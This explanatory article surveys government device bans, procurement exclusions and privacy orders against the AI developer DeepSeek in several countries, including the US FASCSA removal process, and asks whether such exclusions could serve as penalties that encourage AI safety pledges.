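# Government bans and purchasing exclusions aimed at AI developers, and whether they could support safety pledges

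## What does it mean for a government to ban an AI developer?

A government that bans an AI developer usually keeps the company's products out of official use and leaves everyone else free to use them. Since January 2025, the main target of such bans has been DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for cheap and capable language models. Measures called bans range from warnings to staff to restrictions that affect every resident of a country.

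In February 2025 the South Australian Government ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from all official systems and devices, block new installations and forbid staff to use them for work. Staff can still open the app on their private phones. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, another company can also run one on its own servers in Australia or the United States and sell access to it.

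Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The company became widely known on 20 January 2025, when it launched a free chatbot together with R1, a model that DeepSeek said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later the chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. DeepSeek had reported training an earlier model with just under $6 million worth of computing power, and technology shares fell as investors reacted. Lim reported in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (2025) that by 6 February, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had barred DeepSeek from official use, and NASA and the US Navy had barred their staff from using it.

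### The measures, from narrowest to widest

An exclusion is any government measure that keeps a named developer's products out of official use or purchasing. The table below starts with advice, then lists exclusions, and ends with two measures that affect the general public.

| Measure | Who must obey | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to staff | No one | Everything |
| Device ban | Officials, and often contractors, who use government devices | Use on private devices |
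| Network block | Anyone connected to a government network | The same app over another connection |
| Procurement exclusion | Agencies that buy products | Free products, and products already in place |
| Removal order | Agencies that already run the product | Use outside government |
| Flow-down | Contractors and their suppliers | Usually, use in work for other customers |
| Suspension of public downloads | App stores, or the developer | Copies already on people's phones |
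| Order against processing residents' data | The developer | Copies of the model that other people run |

Real measures do not always fit one row. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* is a device ban for most of the state's public bodies, but it is advice for bodies that state law classes as special or exempt, which need only consider following it. Even a body within its scope can depart from it if its head explains why in writing.

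Device bans tend to cover more people than government employees. Victoria's ban extends to contractors, consultants, volunteers and vendors with access to government networks, data or devices. It makes a narrow exception for law enforcement and regulators, who may need to use the app to investigate it. They must keep it on a separate device, away from sensitive conversations, and enter only public information. Private phones that carry work email are harder to deal with. South Australia's ban does not cover these phones, but any agency that allows such access must formally assess the risk. Australian politicians may also keep DeepSeek on their own devices, as Grattan noted in *Government bans DeepSeek from official devices*. The bans single out one supplier, and the WA Government (2025) told its agencies that its position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products.

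On 11 February 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, issued an executive order restricting the use of DeepSeek on more than just state devices. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the order covers employees, contractors and anyone on the state's wireless networks. It therefore applies to a visitor using the wifi in a state office, but no longer applies if the visitor switches to mobile data.

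US federal law treats buying a product and keeping it as separate matters. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, an exclusion order stops agencies buying from a source, and a removal order makes them remove that source's products from their systems. Because DeepSeek's app is free, a purchasing rule alone would not have covered an official who downloaded it. Three officials can issue FASCSA orders, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. The Secretary of Homeland Security acts for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

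In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred federal civilian agencies from buying or keeping DeepSeek products unless they obtain an exception. DHS did not disclose the order until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

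Flow-down extends an exclusion to private companies. The first FASCSA order, which took effect in July 2025, barred intelligence agencies from using products made by the software company Acronis AG. Contractors that support those agencies also had to remove the products, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

How far a flow-down reaches depends on its wording. *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, by DHS chief procurement officer Courtney, prescribed a standard clause for the department's contracts from November 2025. A contractor may not supply a product that a FASCSA order excludes, or use it to perform the contract, but may still use it for other customers. The clause is much stricter about equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. A contractor may not use any system that has such equipment as an essential part, even for work unrelated to the government.

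The clause requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses, but this need not include an audit. A FASCSA order issued after an agency has invited bids applies only if the agency adds it to the bidding documents or the contract.

The remaining two measures affect people who have no dealings with the government. One suspends downloads through the app stores. In April 2019, for instance, Google and Apple blocked the video app TikTok in their Indian stores after a court in Madras asked for a ban. The ban ended eight days later, when the court reversed itself. The other measure bars a developer from processing data about people in the country, but does not forbid residents to run the model. Lim reported that Italy's privacy regulator issued such an order in late January 2025, blocking DeepSeek nationwide over its handling of user data.

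### Hosted services and open weights

That last point depends on how people get access to a language model. A model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to compute replies. Whoever runs the program can see what users type. In a hosted service, the user's text goes to the operator's servers, which compute and return a reply, and the operator can keep a record of both. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file, so anyone with adequate hardware can run the model without contacting the developer again.

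A government office can use the same DeepSeek model in three ways. If an official uses DeepSeek's own app, the text they enter goes to a company whose privacy policy provides for storing personal data in China, as EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes. If the official uses a copy on an American or Australian cloud service, the cloud company receives the text. If the agency runs a copy on its own machines, the text stays with the agency.

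Concern about where data goes is a good reason to block the app, but not to forbid a copy on the agency's own machines. South Australia and Victoria accordingly exempt an open-source model if its entire codebase is open to inspection, it runs locally on a government system and the agency takes suitable precautions. The exemption does not seem to cover a copy on a commercial cloud. It is debatable whether DeepSeek's models qualify, since the company publishes their weights and code but not their training data.

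The DHS order is broader. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it as covering third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Besides its concerns about data, DHS says the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. If so, running a copy locally does not remove that danger.

A ban that also covers products built on DeepSeek's models is harder to enforce. A supplier can build one of these models into a product without saying so, and Udinmwen identifies tracking third-party versions as a major difficulty. DeepSeek has also released versions of other companies' open models that it retrained on text from R1, and it isn't obvious whether a product built on one of those counts as a DeepSeek product. Nobody can recall R1's weights either, because DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, which lets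 people copy, alter and sell it, and copies are already in circulation.

The number of people a measure covers is therefore a poor indicator of how much of a developer's work it affects. Italy's order covered the whole population but did not apply to downloaded copies. The DHS order binds only one layer of one government, but it also applies to other companies' products that use the model.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

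Governments had developed most of these instruments before DeepSeek existed. In 2017 DHS directed federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then put a prohibition into section 1634 of the annual defence act, and the resulting contract rule also covers other firms' products that contain Kaspersky components. According to Mondaq, FASCSA grew out of that episode. It created a standing council of agencies that identifies risky suppliers and recommends exclusion or removal.

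Section 889 of the defence act that Congress passed in 2018 restricts telecommunications equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE, along with certain equipment from three other Chinese firms, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also introduced the rule that contractors may not rely on such equipment even in unrelated work. Kaspersky and Huawei both challenged their exclusions in court.

Device bans became common when governments applied them to TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. Taiwan barred the app from government devices in December 2022. The same month, the US Congress passed a federal ban that also covers equipment used by contractors' employees for contract work. The European Commission and NATO followed within four months.

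In Australia, the procedure had become routine. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, a register of binding security instructions to federal bodies, includes directions on TikTok (April 2023), DeepSeek (4 February 2025) and Kaspersky (21 February 2025). The DeepSeek direction came fifteen days after DeepSeek released R1. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* puts all three on one list.

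### Safety pledges and outsider penalties

Governments imposed all these exclusions because of security concerns, chiefly that a foreign state might use a supplier to spy on its customers or disrupt their systems. Another concern is that AI models themselves could do severe harm, whoever makes them. Some developers respond by making safety pledges, alone or jointly, which are public commitments to limit their models or test them for severe risks. For example, a company might promise to check whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that could.

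Keeping a safety pledge takes time and money, which gives an advantage to competitors that haven't made one. An outsider penalty is one way to reduce that advantage. It falls on those who stay out of an agreement and ends once they join and comply. There is a body of theory, much of it about treaties, on when such penalties work. If agencies bought AI only from developers that had signed a pledge and kept it, the government business that other developers lost would be an outsider penalty.

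For that to work, the developer must be able to end the penalty by changing its conduct. The security exclusions give a developer little opportunity to do so. South Australia's definition of DeepSeek products covers any predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliate of the company, and the US contract clause still applies to Kaspersky if it changes its name. If DeepSeek promised to test its models more carefully, its servers would still be in China and governed by the same law. The exceptions in the DHS order do not help either, because agencies apply for them based on their own needs.

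A government that excludes a developer does not necessarily want more safety limits. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, an American developer, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could deploy its AI, as Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Governments can shut a named developer out of official use, and they have done it quickly. They built that power for security, and it is an open question whether they could also use it to make refusing a safety pledge worse for a developer than joining one.

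## What did governments outside the United States do about DeepSeek?

Privacy regulators and security officials both acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, sometimes in the same country and within days of each other. The regulators mostly objected to how the company handled people's data, including its failure to tell users where the data went. DeepSeek could act on that complaint, and in South Korea it did. The security officials objected to the company's exposure to Chinese law, which it can do very little about.

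### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to ban DeepSeek. It acted after Altroconsumo, a consumer organisation, complained about DeepSeek's terms and how the chatbot worked. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies that run DeepSeek, in Hangzhou and Beijing, which personal data they collected, from what sources and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China (Garante press release, *IA*, 2025). The companies had 20 days to answer, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

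They answered the next day. The formal order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), dates the questions to 28 January and the reply to 29 January. Accounts of the reply date differ, probably because a second press release, Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the reply as received "today", meaning 30 January. The order, which the Garante adopted on 30 January, is more reliable because it gives a date and register number for each letter.

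In their reply, the companies said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. They had already removed the app from Italian app stores. They also argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to them.

The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked and that people who had already registered could log in. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it, so the regulator concluded that the law applied to DeepSeek.

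The Garante then found several breaches. The companies had not properly answered its questions. Their privacy policy was only in English, left out information that the law requires, and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. These gaps made it hard for people to exercise their rights. DeepSeek had not appointed the EU representative required of foreign companies in its position. It also stored users' data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the duty to keep data secure.

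The order imposed a "definitive limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy, which took effect as soon as the companies received it. The limitation is not necessarily permanent, because the Garante issued it as an urgent measure, opened an investigation at the same time and reserved the right to decide differently at the end. Ignoring the order is a criminal offence and can also lead to a fine. The companies had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court.

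The ban was still in force a year later, as *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) noted on 29 January 2026. By then DeepSeek had dealt with some of the Garante's complaints, at least on paper, though it still stored data in China. In February 2025 it added a section for European users to its privacy policy, giving a legal basis for each purpose for which it used their data, and in May it appointed a representative in Vienna.

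The Garante had blocked ChatGPT on similar grounds in March 2023, but it lifted that ban much faster, within weeks, once OpenAI rewrote its privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training. (The regulator still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed.) Christakis and Raj fault DeepSeek for ignoring this precedent, but note that it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing a dozen regulators at once. If it really had no plans for the Italian market, it also had less reason than OpenAI to negotiate.

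### South Korea

In South Korea, security officials and the privacy regulator acted separately. The defence, foreign, interior and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek in early February 2025. On 9 February the country's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, accused DeepSeek of collecting far too much personal information and training its model on everything users typed. Samsung and LG restricted the chatbot on their networks.

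South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent DeepSeek its first questions on 31 January, about two weeks after the service launched there. DeepSeek responded very differently than it had in Italy. It admitted that it had failed to consider Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide, and by late February it had appointed a local representative.

The commission advised DeepSeek to suspend the app until it had fixed the problems. The company agreed and removed the app from the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, as Asia Business Daily (2025) reported from the commission's briefing.

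This was a light measure. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. People with app store accounts registered abroad could even still download the app, according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The commission said a full ban could be controversial while it was still investigating whether DeepSeek had done anything wrong.

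On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking or telling them. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that this may have affected the data of 1.5 million people. The transferred data included the full text of users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

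DeepSeek replied that the cloud company was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek had sent the data to improve security and the user interface. The commission answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts.

By the time the findings came out, DeepSeek had already changed a good deal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) gives the dates:

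- On 17 March it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.
- On 28 March it submitted a new privacy policy with the details that Korean law requires.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to the cloud company.

DeepSeek also fixed several security flaws and introduced age checks, where before it had no way to keep out children under 14. The spy agency had complained that the privacy policy allowed the company to record users' typing patterns. DeepSeek told the commission that it had written that clause before deciding what data to collect and had never collected typing patterns anywhere, and it deleted the clause.

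The commission still recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It also gave advice on children's data, security and local representation. Such recommendations are not binding by themselves, but if a company accepts one within ten days, the law treats it as an enforceable order. The company then has 60 days to report on what it has done. The commission also planned at least two follow-up reviews.

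Nam Seok, who led the investigation, told reporters that DeepSeek could decide for itself to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume*.

On 28 April DeepSeek published the Korean policy and the app returned to both stores, just over ten weeks after it had left. It is unclear whether the company had done everything asked of it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes its acceptance of the recommendations as partial, and quotes an official who could not yet confirm that the prompts sent to the cloud company had been deleted. Christakis and Raj write only that DeepSeek accepted them and reported its compliance. The case formally ended on 27 November 2025, according to a timeline in Digital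 Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025).

The commission did not require DeepSeek to keep Korean data out of China. Korean law allowed the company to send data abroad if it disclosed the transfers and had a proper legal basis, so DeepSeek could comply without moving its servers or changing its owners. Its new policy names four foreign recipients, three of them Chinese, and gives an email address where users can object.

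The commission's recommendations covered how DeepSeek handled the public's data, not the ministries' blocks, so following them did not entitle the company to return to a defence ministry's network.

### Taiwan and Australia

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued an order blocking use of DeepSeek products on 31 January 2025. It covers all government entities and critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power and communications. The ministry cited the danger of information leaking across borders because of DeepSeek's Chinese origin, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* (2025). The order is broader than an ordinary device ban because an electricity company may have to obey it even if the company does no work for the government.

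Australia considered going that far and decided against it. Its main measure is Direction 001-2025, which Stephanie Foster, secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, issued on 4 February 2025 on the advice of the intelligence agencies. Federal agencies must remove and block DeepSeek's products and report to the department that they have done so. South Australia's agencies must also remove and block the products.

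Foster gave two reasons for the ban: the amount of data DeepSeek collects, and the risk that a foreign government would issue "extrajudicial directions" about that data, contrary to Australian law (Foster's direction, quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*).

Foster issued the direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework rather than a dedicated statute. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) describes the framework, a set of government security rules, as government policy. The direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", federal bodies without a separate legal identity, such as departments. The Australian Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology have to comply, but according to HRCareer's *DeepSeek sees government bans*, Australia Post, a government-owned corporation, does not.

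Exemptions from the DeepSeek ban are narrower than those for TikTok. An agency's chief security officer can approve TikTok for any legitimate business reason, but only agencies with national security or regulatory work can seek an exemption for DeepSeek. South Australia also requires exemptions to have a time limit. DeepSeek itself cannot apply for an exemption.

On 5 February, Australian officials gave infrastructure providers, including power companies, banks and transport operators, "strong encouragement" to follow the government's example (Packham, 2025, *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*). The government could have used the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to compel them, and critics asked why it had not. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, argued that an app too risky for public servants could hardly be safe for infrastructure.

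Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described the ban as "country agnostic". Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, disputed this, arguing that the danger came from Chinese laws that compel companies to share data with the intelligence services. Bassi's argument is stronger, because the direction names one company and the worry about orders from a foreign government depends on which government it is. Bassi thought those laws were a good reason for the ban and wanted the government to explain why it went no further.

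Australian governments have since moved towards general lists. Queensland repealed its DeepSeek policy in the month it took effect and replaced it with a broader policy on restricted applications, according to the repeal notice on Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025). In October 2025 Foster issued a direction requiring federal agencies to remove everything on a central "Deny List", citing foreign interference, espionage and sabotage. From 2 February 2026 agencies also needed policies on sharing their risk assessments with each other through the department, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). With this list, the government no longer needs to draft a separate direction for each product it wants to exclude.

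### The Czech Republic, Germany and elsewhere

In 2025, the Czech Republic's national cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's products, and the government then banned DeepSeek from state administration. Such a warning legally requires operators of critical information infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures, although they can choose which ones. Christakis and Raj report that the agency cited China's National Intelligence Law and said it was impossible to verify how the company handles data.

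Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to get DeepSeek's app removed from German app stores but lacked an effective way to do so. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or make its practice comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Under such a notice, the platform examines the content and decides what to do about it. Neither company removed the app, and Germans could still download it in January 2026.

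The commissioner's legal argument is open to doubt. Under the GDPR, a company that transfers data to a country without EU approval must ensure that the data has protection there essentially equivalent to the EU's. China has no such approval, and the commissioner found that DeepSeek had not given convincing evidence of that protection. But Christakis argues that these rules do not apply when users give their data directly to a foreign company. EU guidelines do not count that as a transfer.

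Christakis and Raj stress that DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including those on security and transparency. The distinction affects what the company would have to do, because it can rewrite a privacy notice in a week but can hardly guarantee that Chinese authorities will not ask for data.

Other governments mostly restricted their own staff:

- Canada's chief information officer recommended on 7 February 2025 that departments restrict the chatbot. The agency that runs IT for 43 of them blocked it on the mobile devices it manages.
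- The Netherlands banned civil servants from using it on government devices, citing espionage.
- The Danish parliament removed it from work devices in March 2025.
- Britain's Department for Work and Pensions let staff use some other language models but not DeepSeek. The country's cyber security agency left the choice to the public.

Belgium's federal government banned DeepSeek as a precaution. Christakis and Raj date the ban to February 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek* (2025) gives 11 September. The later date is more plausible, because the circular drew on a June analysis of the AI tools that government services were using.

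India's finance ministry came closest to a rule that treated AI tools from all countries alike. On 29 January 2025 it told staff to avoid all AI tools on office devices, giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. India's technology minister was open to running DeepSeek's models on Indian servers after security checks.

### Which measures could DeepSeek end?

The table compares the main measures. The last column shows what would have to happen for each to end.

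| Measure | Legal basis | Who must obey | Stated reason | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: order against processing residents' data | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | The two DeepSeek companies | Poor information for users, no EU representative, insecure storage in China | A new decision by the Garante, which set no list of conditions |
| South Korea: suspension of new downloads | Regulator's advice, then recommendations under the Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek, which agreed to it | Privacy failings, including undisclosed transfers abroad | Carrying out the recommendations; downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
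| Taiwan: ban on official use | Order of the Ministry of Digital Affairs | Government entities and critical infrastructure | Possible leaks, given the company's Chinese origin | A new decision by the ministry |
| Australia: device ban | Direction 001-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Extensive data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders | Withdrawal of the direction |
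| Czech Republic: warning, then ban on official use | Cyber Security Act for the warning; government resolution for the ban | Infrastructure operators for the warning; state administration for the ban | Chinese intelligence law and unverifiable handling of data | A new decision by the government |
| Germany: notices to app stores | Digital Services Act, Article 16 | No one had to remove the app | Data sent to China without adequate protection | Compliance with the GDPR, which the commissioner had requested |

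South Korea gave DeepSeek specific tasks and a clear reward for completing them. The company began making changes during the investigation, and its app returned to the app stores within four days of the final recommendations.

Christakis and Raj offer other explanations for why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but stalled in Europe. The Korean commission had a reputation for severity and had once ordered a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats that order as the most striking part of the commission's record. South Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any one European country.

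These explanations are plausible, but they don't account for DeepSeek's compliance in Greece. On 21 May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek announced the appointment a week later, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Italy's regulator had already listed the lack of a representative as a breach in January, and Luxembourg's had complained about it in February. Greece isn't an obviously more valuable market than Germany or Italy. Its demand differed because it was for a single action that anyone could verify.

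The German case shows that naming conditions is not enough. Berlin's commissioner also told DeepSeek how to resolve the complaint, but when the company declined, nothing happened to the app. In Italy, DeepSeek faced a penalty, but the Garante had not specified which changes would be enough to lift it, and the company had said it had no interest in the market.

These cases are weaker evidence of how companies would respond to more burdensome demands. DeepSeek had to translate and rewrite a policy, hire an agent, add a setting and stop sending prompts to a supplier. None of this slowed the development of its models or made them less capable. A company might make such changes to regain a market but still refuse a demand that would delay its next model.

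The security bans are different because DeepSeek can do little about the reasons for them. It could collect less data, which would address half of the Australian complaint, and it could even put servers in Sydney. But it would still be a Chinese company, so Foster's concern about orders from a foreign government would remain. A government can withdraw such a ban whenever it likes, perhaps because relations with China improve, but there are no steps DeepSeek can follow to get the ban lifted.

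China's foreign ministry responded to these bans in February 2025 by saying that the Chinese government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would. It also objected to governments defining national security too broadly and politicising trade and technology.

The first part of this reply does not fully answer the Australian objection. Foster was concerned about orders that conflict with Australian law, and an order can be legal in China and still conflict with it. But the reasons she gave for the direction describe a risk, and do not mention any case in which Chinese authorities had obtained a user's data from DeepSeek.

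The complaint about politics has some merit too. Nam acknowledged when announcing the Korean findings that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and said DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission. A government worried only about staff pasting confidential documents into foreign chatbots could have told them to avoid ChatGPT too, as India's finance ministry did. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic were worried about which state could demand the data, and neither DeepSeek nor its users can control that.

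## How did the United States come to remove DeepSeek from federal systems?

Individual US agencies blocked DeepSeek within days of R1's release in January 2025, but another 18 months passed before the federal government ordered all its civilian agencies to remove it. In the meantime, states banned it from their own devices and Congress restricted it on defence and intelligence systems. The executive branch issued the order for civilian agencies, using a procedure it had first tried in 2025.

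### The first agencies and states

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the US Navy emailed staff warning them not to use DeepSeek for work or personal purposes, because of security and ethical concerns about the model's origin. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, started blocking the chatbot on 28 January, after some Pentagon employees had already used it on work computers. NASA barred it from agency devices on 31 January, and bureaus of the Commerce Department had done the same by mid-March.

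None of these agencies needed a new law, because an agency can decide what runs on its own network. But each decision covered only that agency, so officials at departments that had not banned the app could keep using it.

Texas was the first state to act. On 31 January Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from government devices, together with two social media apps (RedNote and Lemon8) and three share-trading apps (Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo). The governors of New York and Virginia followed on 10 and 11 February. LexBlog noted that legislators in Georgia and Kansas took the lead instead, with bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models. Other states followed later, including Alabama, which in March banned both DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent from another start-up with Chinese founders.

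States either named companies or defined a class of products. Virginia's order names DeepSeek and extends to contractors and to visitors on the state's wifi. The Kansas bill, HB 2313, which became law in April 2025, covers DeepSeek and other AI platforms controlled by a "country of concern", a group that includes China.

If another Chinese company launches a chatbot, Virginia's governor would have to issue a new order to ban it, while the Kansas law may already apply. But a ban that names DeepSeek is easier to apply, because it can be hard to tell who controls an unfamiliar company. Manus, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Alabama's ban still covers Manus because it lists the company by name, but under a rule like the Kansas one, officials would have to decide whether China still controlled it.

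A company banned under Virginia's order stays banned unless the governor changes the order, while under the Kansas law a company could in principle escape the ban by changing its owners. Neither state offers a way out to a developer that improves its conduct but keeps the same owners.

### What Congress did

In early February 2025, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House of Representatives. Both sat on the House intelligence committee. Inside Global Tech reported that Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire" and said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data.

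The bill followed the pattern of the 2022 law on TikTok. It gave the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from agencies' technology, and also covered successor services from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company. Inside Global Tech pointed out that procurement regulators could extend such a ban to all federal contractors, perhaps including firms that sell ordinary commercial products or have very small contracts.

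A second bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, took the same approach as Kansas. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, introduced it in June 2025. It would have required a council of federal agencies to publish and update a list of AI from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agencies could not have bought or used anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research. A company could have had its product removed from the list by proving that none of those countries controlled it.

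Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, but Congress put narrower restrictions into the annual defence act, which became law that December. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, and limits contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. The act also covers DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which is the part Bot Mutiny mentions, citing TechCrunch. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Justice Department still had no common rule on DeepSeek.

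### How a FASCSA order works

FASCSA, the 2018 supply chain law, allowed the executive branch to fill this gap without waiting for Congress. (The Pentagon used a separate power in the same Act against Anthropic in 2026, which led to a dispute over what counts as a "supply chain risk".)

The Act can target companies that sell nothing to the government. Its implementing regulation, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines a source as any non-federal supplier "or potential supplier" at any tier. DeepSeek qualifies if its model could reach an agency inside another company's product.

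The ordinary procedure runs as follows:

1. **Investigation.** The Federal Acquisition Security Council examines a supplier. An official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members come from agencies including Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and Commerce. The council considers, among other things, whether a foreign government controls the supplier, what data the product could reach, and whether anyone could reduce the risk.
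2. **Recommendation.** If the council favours exclusion or removal, it must explain why and say which less intrusive measures it considered.
3. **Notice.** The council informs the supplier, which has 30 days to send evidence and arguments against the recommendation. The notice must give the basis for the recommendation as far as national security allows. Where practicable, it also describes steps the supplier could take that might lead the council to withdraw the recommendation. All this stays confidential unless an order follows.
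4. **Order.** One of the three officials with power to issue orders reviews the file and decides whether to issue one for the systems in their charge.
5. **Exceptions.** An agency that cannot comply may ask the official who issued the order to exempt it.
6. **Review.** The official must review each order at least once a year and can rescind it. The supplier has 60 days from notification to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

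The court can set an order aside if it is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds the official's powers, lacks substantial support in the record, or was issued without following the required procedure. The government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

An exclusion order affects existing contracts as well as new ones. *4.2303 FASCSA orders*, part of the federal purchasing rules, bars agencies from extending or renewing a contract for an excluded product. Under the same rule, all three officials can jointly issue a government-wide order. Inside Government Contracts (2025) adds that an exclusion can apply at any level of the supply chain, and that a removal order can cover federal systems run by contractors.

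The 2020 interim rule on GovInfo does not affect private companies' own systems unless an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. Contractors find orders by searching for "FASCSA order" in the System for Award Management, a public procurement database. If an order is not in the database, the agency can still apply it to a new contract by naming it in the bidding documents.

The contract clauses needed to enforce such orders came into use in December 2023, but the government didn't announce the first order, against Acronis, until nearly two years later. That order took effect on 11 July 2025 and appeared in the database on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis. It has no end date.

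The database entry, as quoted by Crowell & Moring (2025), covers all of Acronis' subsidiaries and affiliates "doing business under various names". The entry gives no reason for the exclusion. The National Law Review called the order sparse and noted that it gave no reason either.

### The order against DeepSeek

DHS published much more about DeepSeek. Its 20 October 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, included the text of Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated 24 July. According to Bot Mutiny, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order after reviewing the council's recommendation and evidence.

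If DHS gave DeepSeek the full 30 days to respond, the company must have received the council's notice by about 24 June. Around that time, another part of the government was considering more open action against it. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported on 17 June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the businesses on it, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

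The removal order was a milder step because it applied only to the government's own systems, and DHS did not disclose it for 88 days. The same diplomatic caution might explain the delay. But the order against Acronis, a Swiss company, took ten weeks to appear, so agencies may just be slow to publish these orders.

The order names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. and its affiliates, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). It applies to civilian agencies of the executive branch, not to Congress or the courts. It also excludes those agencies' national security systems and the systems they use for the most sensitive intelligence. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order also covers contractors and subcontractors that serve the agencies.

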